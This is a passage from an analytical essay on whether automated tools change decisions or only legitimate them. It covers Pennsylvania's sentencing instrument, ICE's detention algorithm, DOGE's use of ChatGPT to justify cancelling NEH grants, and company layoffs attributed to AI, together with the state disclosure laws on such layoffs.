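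Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other legal officials in Pennsylvania, where criminal courts were supposed to consult a new Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. Most of the judges ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Some did not know their courts were supposed to use it, and one did not know where its recommendation would appear.

Judges dismissed the tool more because it had little left to offer them than because they distrusted algorithms. Most of them wanted more data at sentencing, and even self-described "cheerleaders" for risk assessment dismissed it. Activists, lawyers and academics had spent years pressing the state's sentencing commission to remove the tool's most controversial features, including the display of risk scores to judges. After that, judges received only a suggestion to order "additional information", usually a background report, on low-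 and high-risk defendants. In many counties, judges could learn everything in those reports by talking to the defendant, and ordering one could take 60 days. One judge refused to keep people in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

Judges might understate a tool's influence to protect their image as independent, but in this case the sentencing commission's initial analysis of the data also found no effect.

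Pennsylvania's sentencing tool benefited the state more than its judges, who never opened it and so had no reason to cite it as cover. The legislature had ordered the tool in 2010, and the commission spent nearly a decade developing a version that satisfied the order. Pruss argues that this creates a false impression that Pennsylvania has taken an evidence-based step against mass incarceration. A count of states with official sentencing algorithms would include Pennsylvania, even though its judges were sentencing people much as they had before.

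## What if the organization sets the tool to give the answer it wants?

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission removed features from its tool until judges had little reason to consult it. An organization can also adjust a tool to recommend what its leaders already want. Such a tool can still affect decisions, even though the policy came before the output. If the lending agency's director lowers the cutoff for refusal and officers follow it, the tool changes who gets a loan.

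Whether an organization that adjusts a tool is using it to legitimate a decision it would have made anyway depends on what staff would have done without the adjustment. Two US government cases provide some evidence. Immigration authorities removed an option from a rule-based detention system, and officials elsewhere used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling grants.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

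Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has to decide which of the people it arrests to detain while their immigration cases proceed. Since about 2012, its officers have used an automated system called the Risk Classification Assessment, which applies written rules to the facts of each case. It checks whether the law requires detention and whether the person has a special vulnerability, and it assigns levels for flight risk and danger to the public. Based on these, it recommends whether to detain the person and sometimes makes a recommendation on bond.

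Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, published the system's method for the first time, after freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit. At the time, the Department of Homeland Security was arresting as many as 500,000 migrants a year and detaining more than 350,000 of them through ICE. Evans and Koulish conclude that political preferences, rather than evidence of risk, drove the algorithm, and that the system "supplied a veneer of risk to a tool of punishment".

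That criticism concerns how the agency built its tool, and it leaves open whether the recommendations changed who stayed in custody. There are reasons to suspect that officers would have detained the same people anyway. Chugh (2022) notes that ICE released very few people even when the tool was new. *The Human Factor* (2021) compares how often officers disagreed with low and high risk scores. It finds that the political context affected their disagreement, and describes how that disagreement informed a more punitive version of the tool. *Punishing With Impunity*, a follow-up to Evans and Koulish's article, found that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people. To some extent, the agency may have been adjusting the tool to match what its officers already did.

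Until 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After a change that year, it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the change to estimate its effect. A new president's priorities or a different mix of arrests could also reduce releases, but their effects would probably build up over months. If releases dropped as soon as the software changed, the software is more likely to be the cause.

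Hausman found that removing the recommendation cut releases from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%, so about 50 more people stayed in custody for every 1,000 decisions. Tian and Pearl's limits imply that the change caused at least 50 of the resulting 950 detentions, or 5%. It caused at most 100 of them, or 11%, because ICE would have released only 100 people under the old version. The range is much narrower than in the loan example because releases were already rare.

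So about nine in ten of these detentions would have happened under the old tool too. But people whom ICE would have released under the old version now had at least a 50% chance of staying in custody. Both calculations assume that the cases before and after the change were similar. This is plausible because the change was sudden, but a randomized trial would give more assurance.

Officers overrode the tool's detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. To keep releasing the same people, they would have had to override it more often than they did, because it no longer recommended releasing anyone. An auditor who tracked only the override rate would have seen little change while releases fell by half.

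Supervisors became more likely to overrule an officer's release when it went against the tool's advice, according to Hausman. Releases that had once matched the official recommendation now contradicted it. Some officers may have trusted the new advice, while others may have detained people they preferred to release because they expected a supervisor to reverse them. The tool could therefore have changed decisions without changing anyone's view of the detainee, as it did for the loan officer who wanted cover.

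Albright notes that the tool's predictions changed too, so it is less certain which part of the change mattered. Officers may also have taken the removal of the "release" option as an order, since it made the agency's wishes easy to guess. A memo might have had the same effect. Hausman compares two versions of the tool, so the comparison can't show whether software reduced releases more than a written instruction would have.

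A memo banning release would have been easy to recognize as a policy, but a recommendation to detain in one person's file looks like a judgment about that person. AI did change the decision for the additional people held in custody, but individual risk was a misleading explanation for their detention. Kentucky lawmakers also chose which outcome to favor, and a recommendation changed decisions there too, but the legislature had stated its preference in a public statute.

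### Three weeks at the humanities endowment

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museums and documentaries. Outside experts, agency staff and a national council review each proposal before the chair decides. The agency almost never cancels a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, and the ones he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their awards.

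In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and individual grantees sued. McMahon (2026) ruled for them in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which reconstructs the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to stop funding what the administration called gender ideology. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to find grants the agency might cancel.

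Then the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body Trump had created that January, sent Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh to the agency. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Before they first met NEH's leaders on March 12, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay". He sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he admitted were subjective.

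On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still unspent, and he suggested the government could claw that money back. McDonald later testified that the aim was, as far as possible, to "start afresh" with "a clean slate".

After DOGE received the staff ratings on March 13, Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of the grants that staff had rated "not applicable." With each one, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions in all, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary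 Judgment* (2026), a brief from one of the groups that sued.

ChatGPT answered yes for a scholarly edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, on the grounds that it would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. It also answered yes for repairs to the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York, and for digitizing old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra. Fox copied the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings to produce a list of 1,057 grants marked as DEI.

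McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On April 1, he asked Fox to spare projects if the rationale itself showed that they had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. They also targeted the remaining grants from the Biden years, which neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

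DOGE sent the notices over McDonald's typed signature. The standard letter that McMahon reproduces told grantees that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda, and it mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. As in ProPublica's account of Cigna, software was used out of the recipients' sight, and the letter carried a person's name. ChatGPT's reasons went into an internal spreadsheet, and the government's lawyers had to explain the tool's role only after the plaintiffs sued.

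### What did ChatGPT change?

Fox used ChatGPT in a way that could only lengthen the list of grants to terminate. He ran it on grants that staff had cleared, where a "yes" could put a grant at risk of termination, and he accepted the staff's flags without asking ChatGPT to check them. He testified that he was looking for additional grants to terminate.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what DOGE wanted and invented reasons to satisfy it. That is possible, but ChatGPT answered no for some grants, including one for a program in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would discuss war literature. The question's wording alone could explain many of the odd results. Fox asked whether each project related to DEI "at all", and most humanities work has some connection, however slight, to culture, identity or access.

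Judging by the final numbers, ChatGPT's answers seem to have made little difference to most grants. The figures for grants without a DEI label come from subtraction, so they are approximate.

| | Cancelled | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Grants marked as DEI | 1,057 | 0 |
| Grants not marked as DEI | about 420 | about 40 |

Fox and Cavanaugh cancelled about nine in ten of the grants that had no DEI label without a rationale from ChatGPT or a flag from the staff, so they probably didn't need either to cancel most of the others. The "Biden Grants" spreadsheet is further evidence of this, because Cavanaugh sent it before DOGE had the staff ratings that Fox used to choose grants for ChatGPT.

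The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many cancellations ChatGPT caused. About 1,517 grants were at stake. If the 1,162 descriptions that Fox submitted were all among these, about 355 grants never went through ChatGPT. If staff ratings supplied the DEI labels for all 355, ChatGPT supplied the other 700 or so. Without a label, those 700 grants might have had the same 9% chance of survival as the unmarked ones, and about 60 would have survived. On these assumptions, ChatGPT caused about 4% of the cancellations, and the rest would have happened without it.

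The true figure could be higher or lower, since the grants that ChatGPT linked to DEI were not a random sample. A documentary about a massacre of Black Americans after the Civil War would have had poor prospects with or without the label. But Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so a grant with the label could not survive. The label may have been decisive for some of the projects that had least to do with DEI. The government kept grants on Victorian poets, a German philosopher and an Italian composer, and the edition of Roman laws was a similar kind of project.

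One could object that this calculation assumes the final sweep would have happened anyway. Wolfson at first understood the review to be about DEI, and Fox and Cavanaugh made clear only later that they would also cancel other grants that didn't fit the administration's priorities. They may have decided to cut more as the list grew. If my rough figures are right, the staff ratings alone would have produced about 355 DEI labels, and ChatGPT roughly tripled that number. Having marked more than 1,000 grants, the two men may have found it easier to cancel nearly all the rest. In that case, ChatGPT would have contributed to many more of the cuts, including some to grants for which it had answered no.

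This is possible, but the evidence for an early and broad aim is stronger. The March 12 spreadsheet covered Biden-era grants in general, and Cavanaugh described his team's purpose as reducing spending at "useless small agencies". He also testified that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees couldn't stall. ChatGPT saved time, since two people would have needed much longer to write hundreds of rationales by hand. But writing no rationales would have been even faster, and they wrote none for the 420 or so unmarked grants.

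Fox also had a keyword list, a cruder substitute for ChatGPT. It would have caught the documentary about the massacre if it included "Black", but probably not the Roman laws. ChatGPT may therefore have added about 700 grants to the DEI list compared with using no tool, but it would have added fewer compared with a keyword search.

The rationales also did little to persuade anyone. McDonald read some of them and concluded that they gave no grounds for cancelling the projects, but the cancellations went ahead. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could point to a case where he had disagreed with a DEI rationale and spared the grant. Like other low override rates, this is as consistent with a decision already made as with deference to the tool.

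### Why the court did not have to decide

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because the government had penalized grantees for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for their perceived ties to the previous administration. They also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar traits to choose which grants to cancel. None of these conclusions required her to determine which grants would have survived without ChatGPT.

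Two statements in her opinion would conflict as answers to that question. She writes that the government terminated the 1,057 marked grants because of their perceived link to DEI, and on "that basis alone". Elsewhere she writes that officials "uniformly flagged" grants because they came from the Biden years. If the second statement is right, most marked grants would have lost their funding even without the DEI label. The difference hardly matters legally, because she held both reasons unconstitutional and gave both groups of grantees the same remedy.

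The government argued that the court would have to examine each grant to see whether it really involved DEI. McMahon replied that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because DOGE marked a grant for termination once it had the label. This describes DOGE's procedure, but a grant that went through it could still have been certain to lose its funding another way, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed.

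The history of the case also shows that the free-speech ruling depended little on ChatGPT. McMahon had already found in 2025 that the First Amendment claim was likely to succeed, before the court had details of DOGE's use of the chatbot. ChatGPT mattered more to the equal protection claim, which the plaintiffs added later. McMahon found that for hundreds of grants, the rationales made clear that ChatGPT had marked the grant solely because it involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. When lawyers asked Fox why the documentary about the massacre counted as DEI, he answered that it focused on "a singular race". Fox had used ChatGPT to produce reasons for cancelling grants, and those reasons became evidence that the cancellations were unlawful.

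According to McMahon, the government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. In the passage she quotes from its brief, the government makes a milder claim, that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out context in the grant descriptions and inform the rationales. She rejected the defense either way, because DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She compared the argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and to lawyers blaming AI for invented citations in their briefs.

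This reasoning doesn't depend on how much ChatGPT influenced the outcome. If it changed nothing, Fox and Cavanaugh made the decisions themselves. If some grants made the list because of ChatGPT, it was answering a question Fox had written, and he adopted the answers. The ruling is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind judges in other cases.

McMahon also described McDonald's name on the letters as a "fig leaf". He testified that he "was the final decider", but he couldn't explain why some grants survived and others didn't, and he had called it DOGE's decision in an email. McMahon barred the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to rescind the notices, but she did not require immediate payment.

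### From 27 documents to about 3,700 more

In its first account of the decision, the government left out nearly all of this. It gave the court 27 documents, all from NEH, as the administrative record, meaning the material officials had considered in making the decision. The documents contained no explanation of how the grants were selected and nothing about keyword searches or generative AI.

In December 2025, McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record and ordered the government to add to it. She also allowed the plaintiffs to seek documents and testimony from everyone involved in the decision. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. These and the officials' testimony revealed the keyword lists, the ChatGPT question and the role of people outside NEH. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for records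 in good faith.

The new evidence changed the result on one claim, that DOGE had acted without legal authority. In 2025, the judge had thought the plaintiffs unlikely to prove it. By May 2026, she had read McDonald's email telling Fox that the decision was DOGE's, and Cavanaugh's testimony that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's advice, and she ruled for the plaintiffs on that claim too. Someone who had only the letters and the first 27 documents would have had no reason to ask about AI.

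Some messages could not be recovered because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions over the loss, but McMahon refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to keep evidence from the court. Messages from mid-March might have shown whether Fox and Cavanaugh had settled on a near-total cut before Fox turned to ChatGPT. But both men testified that they used Signal mainly for logistics and brief updates, so the messages may have contained little about the grants.

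## Did AI cause the layoffs that companies attribute to it?

Grantees learned through a lawsuit how officials had used ChatGPT at the humanities endowment. Laid-off workers seldom get such evidence, so most of what the public knows about AI and layoffs comes from companies' announcements. US employers attributed 142,393 planned job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts they announced, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). The total for the same period in 2025 was 54,694.

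### What the count measures

These figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. It collects announcements of job cuts and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. Its AI total therefore includes any cuts that an employer attributes to AI, whether or not software has taken over the work, and leaves out cuts where software did replace workers but the employer called it a reorganization.

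The categories also overlap. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) lists "DOGE Impact" as the leading reason for that year's cuts, with 293,753 planned layoffs, and has a separate category for tariffs. Those labels name events, whereas "restructuring" only describes what a company did. If a manufacturer reorganizes around AI because its sales are falling, its cuts could reasonably go under restructuring, the economy or AI. Challenger also has a category for "technological update", which by July 2025 held about 20,000 of that year's cuts, twice as many as the AI category. Some of those may have involved AI too.

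AI's share of announced job cuts has grown partly because other cuts have fallen. Employers announced 692,510 cuts through November 2026, down from 1,170,821 a year earlier, according to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Fewer government cuts accounted for more than half of that drop. Had the total stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have made up 12% of it. But the number of cuts attributed to AI also rose by 160%, which the smaller total can't explain.

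A few large announcements can greatly change the monthly figures. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That month Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, announced that it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld reports that consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and that cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 a year earlier to 15,790. One plan may therefore account for most of the month's AI total. In that case, many of the jobs counted in November still exist, and some will be cut only in 2029 or 2030, if the automation works.

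### What "because of AI" can mean

A company may attribute layoffs to AI because software already does the work. An insurer in this position should be able to name the software, its tasks and the date it went into service. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labor-data firm Lightcast similarly want a company's plan to specify the work that AI changes.

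The insurer may instead sincerely expect software to do the work, and may turn out to be wrong. Or it may cut jobs to pay for AI investment, in which case spending on AI causes the cuts, but the remaining staff still have to do the work.

AI can also cause layoffs by drawing away a company's customers. In October 2025 the online study service Chegg cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and a loss of visitors from Google. Students had gone elsewhere for answers, so AI led to these layoffs whether or not Chegg used it.

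Finally, AI may be a pretext. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic, or that wants to move the work to a cheaper country, may cite AI because it is a more attractive explanation. The company would have made the same cuts without AI, so AI did not cause them.

Sam Altman described this last group at an AI summit in India in February 2026. He said that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", but that AI was also displacing some workers, and that he did not know the proportions. Altman sells AI, so he has reasons both to play down job losses and to advertise what his products can replace. Forrester argued in January 2026 that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature, tested application ready to take over the work. That would rule out the first meaning for those companies, but it would not show whether they were pretending or just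 optimistic.

### Amazon's changing explanations

Amazon's managers have described AI's role in its job cuts in several ways. In June 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy told staff that AI would "reduce our total corporate workforce as we get efficiency gains" (quoted in Office of Senator Sanders, *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*, 2025). On October 28, the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, called AI transformative and said Amazon needed fewer layers of management.

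Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He attributed them to culture, saying Amazon had grown so quickly for several years that it ended up with too many people and too many layers. When Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026, it again cited layers and bureaucracy.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. The June message was a forecast, and in October Jassy did not rule out that AI might lead to later cuts. If he was right about the October cuts, they corrected earlier over-hiring, and AI was at most one reason to want a leaner company. But anyone who remembered the June message could easily have taken the October cuts for AI layoffs. How these cuts are classified matters for the national count, because 14,000 jobs equal about a quarter of the cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in the first eleven months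 of 2025.

Amazon was also spending heavily on AI. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for data centers. If each of the 30,000 lost jobs had cost $250,000 a year, eliminating them would save $7.5 billion a year, less than 4% of the planned spending. The savings could not pay for the data centers, though they might reassure investors who worry about the spending.

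### Block and Salesforce

Block made one of the clearest claims that AI caused its layoffs. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. He wrote that the business was strong, and that AI tools combined with "smaller and flatter teams" had changed how to run a company.

When Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025, Dorsey told staff that he was not trying to replace people with AI. AI was already fashionable, so he could have cited it as the reason then. Because he didn't, his 2026 explanation is somewhat more likely to be sincere.

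The main reason for doubt is Block's earlier growth, from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023. Dorsey conceded that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, but said he had dealt with the cause, a duplicated company structure, in 2024. A company that has tripled its staff in four years probably has some jobs it could cut without any new technology.

Dorsey also said that he could have made the cuts gradually as AI changed the work, but preferred to make them all at once. Some of the 4,000 people were therefore probably laid off before software could do their jobs. Block's layoffs seem to have resulted mostly from what its managers expected AI to do, and partly from earlier over-hiring. If the managers had expected nothing from AI, they would have had little reason to halve the staff of a growing business, though they might well have made a smaller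 cut.

The evidence that a working system came first is better for Salesforce, which sells business software. The company put its own AI agents on its customer help site in 2024. In an interview published around the start of September 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said he had reduced the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", and that AI was handling about half of customer conversations. His claim is about a specific system and specific work, and the system was running before he described the reduction.

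But Salesforce sells those same agents, so Benioff was also advertising a product. The company gave a milder account, saying that the agents had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of people into other jobs. A fall of 4,000 in one department therefore does not mean that 4,000 people were laid off. That September, Salesforce filed a layoff notice with California covering 262 workers in San Francisco, but the state did not ask at the time whether AI was the reason.

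If the agents did cut the number of cases, AI caused much of the fall in support jobs. To check this, an outsider would need monthly case numbers from before and after the launch, and data on any growth in support staff abroad or at contractors. If cases per customer stayed level while contractors answered more of them, the claim that AI caused the job losses would look much weaker.

### When the work comes back

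A company that attributes layoffs to AI and later rehires the workers may have made a sincere mistake, so rehiring does not prove that AI was a pretext. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls reaching staff. The employees' union disputed this, reporting that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the decision and accepted that the jobs had not been redundant.

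The bank had a real system and named the work it was supposed to do. Without the system, the bank would probably not have chosen those 45 jobs, so AI caused the decision even though it couldn't do the work. Reversing layoffs attributed to AI therefore doesn't always mean that the company was AI washing.

When a company resumes hiring people for work it had given to AI, the hiring can hide real displacement, as at the Swedish payments company Klarna. In early 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. But later that year, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 agents. Klarna could hire some people back and still employ far fewer than it would have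 without the software.

If a company rehires after layoffs it attributed to AI, the location and pay of the new jobs are better evidence of whether AI caused the layoffs than the rehiring itself. Forrester predicted that companies would quietly refill half of the jobs they cut because of AI, but abroad or at lower salaries. If a company cuts 300 support jobs in Ohio, cites AI and recruits 280 support workers in another country within months, it has moved the work, and AI was probably a pretext. If it instead recruits only 40 people to handle the complaints that software gets wrong, AI may have replaced most of the other workers. Forrester's figure is a forecast, so it can't show how common either pattern has been.

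### The case for real displacement

Over-hiring can explain why a company had more staff than it needed in 2026, but not why it waited until then to dismiss them. Technology companies hired most heavily in 2020–2022, and many made large cuts soon afterwards without citing AI. Better software could explain the later timing, but so could weak sales, expensive borrowing or the example of a competitor. Over-hiring and AI can also both contribute to a layoff, since a company can have too many managers and own software that does some of their work.

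Announcements can also understate AI's effect. When software takes over part of a job, a company can employ fewer people without layoffs by not replacing those who leave, as Salesforce described, or by not advertising positions it would otherwise have filled. Klarna got much smaller this way. These reductions don't appear in counts of announced layoffs, so researchers have to look for them in employment data, which don't depend on what companies say.

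Some employers have reasons not to mention AI when it causes layoffs. Blaming AI can make the remaining staff fear for their own jobs and can draw attention from unions and politicians. When New York announced its plan to ask employers about automation, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) described employers' possible reluctance to admit such layoffs as an obstacle. A company that replaces its claims department with AI may therefore call the layoffs a "simplification", and Challenger would have no reason to count them under AI.

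Companies that don't sell AI have also begun attributing layoffs to it. Benioff had a product to promote, but a soap maker or car insurer has less to gain from advertising what AI can do. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that more employers outside technology linked their November cuts to automation. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, the most on record for their industry, according to Blumenfeld. Allstate plans to reduce its workforce through an AI efficiency project, according to CFi.CN.

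Insurance and factory supply also have plenty of work that software and machines could plausibly take over. But Giella reports that Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the count, said these employers were tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". His statement is better evidence that they expect AI to displace workers than that it already has. It is still evidence against pretext, because a manager who only needed an excuse for this quarter's cuts would have little use for a plan that runs to 2030.

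A company's claim that AI replaced workers is most credible when it names a system that already handles a large volume of routine work, as Salesforce did, and less credible when it cuts a round percentage of jobs across many departments. The 142,393 figure includes cuts that would have happened anyway and leaves out many that nobody announced, so the number of jobs that AI eliminated could be higher or lower.

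### An empty checkbox in New York

Federal and state WARN (Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification) acts also require employers to give the government advance notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its form for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that check it must name the technology.

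Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that 162 employers filed more than 750 WARN notices in New York over nearly a year, covering almost 28,300 workers, and that none cited AI. According to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026), these employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools. In May 2026, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still found no notice that attributed layoffs to AI or automation. Giella repeated in December that there had been none, but she was describing the first year after the change and may not have covered the most recent filings.

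The zero is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be. Nationally, employers attributed 4.7% of the cuts they announced through November 2025 to AI. The same share of New York's 28,300 workers would be about 1,300 people, roughly the total for seven or eight average filers. However, AI-attributed cuts are concentrated in a few very large announcements, and New York may have had few of them.

Companies' public claims about AI may be false, with managers telling investors an appealing story and giving the ordinary reason on government forms. The reasons on New York's notices included economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation. This explanation would fit the survey in which 59% of hiring managers said they emphasize AI because stakeholders respond to it better.

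Alternatively, employers may be failing to report AI's role. They gain nothing by ticking the box, and doing so could bring bad publicity. They may also be unsure whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only reason for the layoffs. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory, but National Law Review points out that New York never amended the WARN statute itself. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Newsweek that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state gives clear guidance.

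Both readings may be right about different companies. One could test which applies by comparing a company's public statements about a layoff with its filing for the same layoff. Amazon is less inconsistent than it looks, since Jassy had already told investors that AI was not driving the cuts. Goldman Sachs is harder to judge. It told staff in October 2025 that it would limit hiring and cut some jobs as it reorganized around AI, but the people covered by a New York notice may have lost their jobs for other reasons. A company would clearly contradict itself if it publicly credited software with replacing a New York department and then left the box blank on the notice for that department.

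The zero is therefore weak evidence about how many jobs AI eliminated in New York. It is stronger evidence that employers' public statements and official filings differ, so an estimate based on only one could be badly wrong.

### What counts as an AI layoff in law

New York's wording is broad because automation only has to have *contributed*. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, is also broad. Giella writes that WARN notices under it must address whether cuts are "connected to AI deployment or other technological changes", but she mentions no specific penalty for a wrong answer. A company that cut marketing jobs to pay for AI software might have to report a connection even though the software replaced nobody in marketing.

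California chose a narrower definition and asks for much more detail. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30, 2026. It applies when AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions" causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part", according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The employer must then write "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice and state:

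- how many layoffs are substantially due to the technology, with the occupations and locations
- which of the workers' job functions the technology will automate
- what type of AI or other technology is responsible.

On a plain reading, the five meanings of "because of AI" would fare differently under this definition.

| What the company means | Did AI cause the cut? | Reportable under SB 951? |
|---|---|---|
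| Software now does the work | Yes, if the cut would not have happened without it | Yes |
| Managers expect software to do the work | Their belief about AI did | Probably, if they plan to automate those jobs |
| The company needs money for AI | AI spending did | Probably not |
| AI has taken the company's customers | Other companies' AI did | Probably not |
| AI is a pretext | No | No |

People will disagree about what counts as a "substantial part." Suppose a manufacturer that must cut 400 jobs for lack of orders picks the 400 that AI can most easily do. It could, in good faith, either report those layoffs as technological displacement or leave them out.

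According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, SB 951 did not change the existing penalties, the 60-day notice period or the size of layoff that the law covers. An employer that fails to give the required notice faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, or $30,000 over 60 days. That is trivial for a company the size of Amazon, so compliance may depend more on companies' fear of being caught contradicting themselves. The state must publish a summary of the notices it receives, which anyone will be able to compare with what the same companies tell investors.

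The legislature also weakened the bill before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) lists earlier versions that would have required 90 days' notice and given displaced workers at larger employers the first chance at other jobs there. Employers would also have had to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The enacted law instead orders a report on AI and hiring by January 2028, which may include recommendations for such a notice. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill over compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

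Dropping the hiring notice leaves a large gap. The law covers workplaces with at least 75 people and layoffs of 50 or more within 30 days. A company that lets 400 support workers leave over two years and replaces none of them would not have to report anything, even if software had taken over all of their work. It's also unclear when the first notices will arrive. The enacted text has no start date, so it would normally take effect on January 1, 2027, but Giella gives July 2027.

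New York's legislators have also tried to cover hiring. In June 2026 both houses passed a bill that may require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). A separate proposal would give displaced workers a 90-day transition period with pay or retraining, according to National Law Review. It would also fine employers up to $10,000 a day for willful violations, 20 times California's maximum.

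US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. According to Giella, the bill would have the Department of Labor collect reports from private employers and federal agencies on layoffs linked to AI, and publish the results. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026, and one of them, Sara Jacobs, said it would also produce data on hiring and retraining. Giella still listed both as bills in early December. In most states, then, a company can publicly cite AI for a layoff without having to tell the government whether AI was the reason.

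## Who is responsible when AI was only the stated reason?

A company that was going to cut 400 jobs anyway is still responsible for the cuts, even if it tells the public that AI made those jobs unnecessary. It has also misled the workers about why they lost their jobs, which is a separate wrong. Responsibility is harder to assign when AI did change the decision, because the firm that built the software and the employee who approved its output may also be partly responsible.

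### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) describe a way of avoiding responsibility that they call *agency laundering*. Just as a money launderer mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business, someone who launders their agency mixes their own decision with the work of a committee or a machine so that others don't ask for their reasons.

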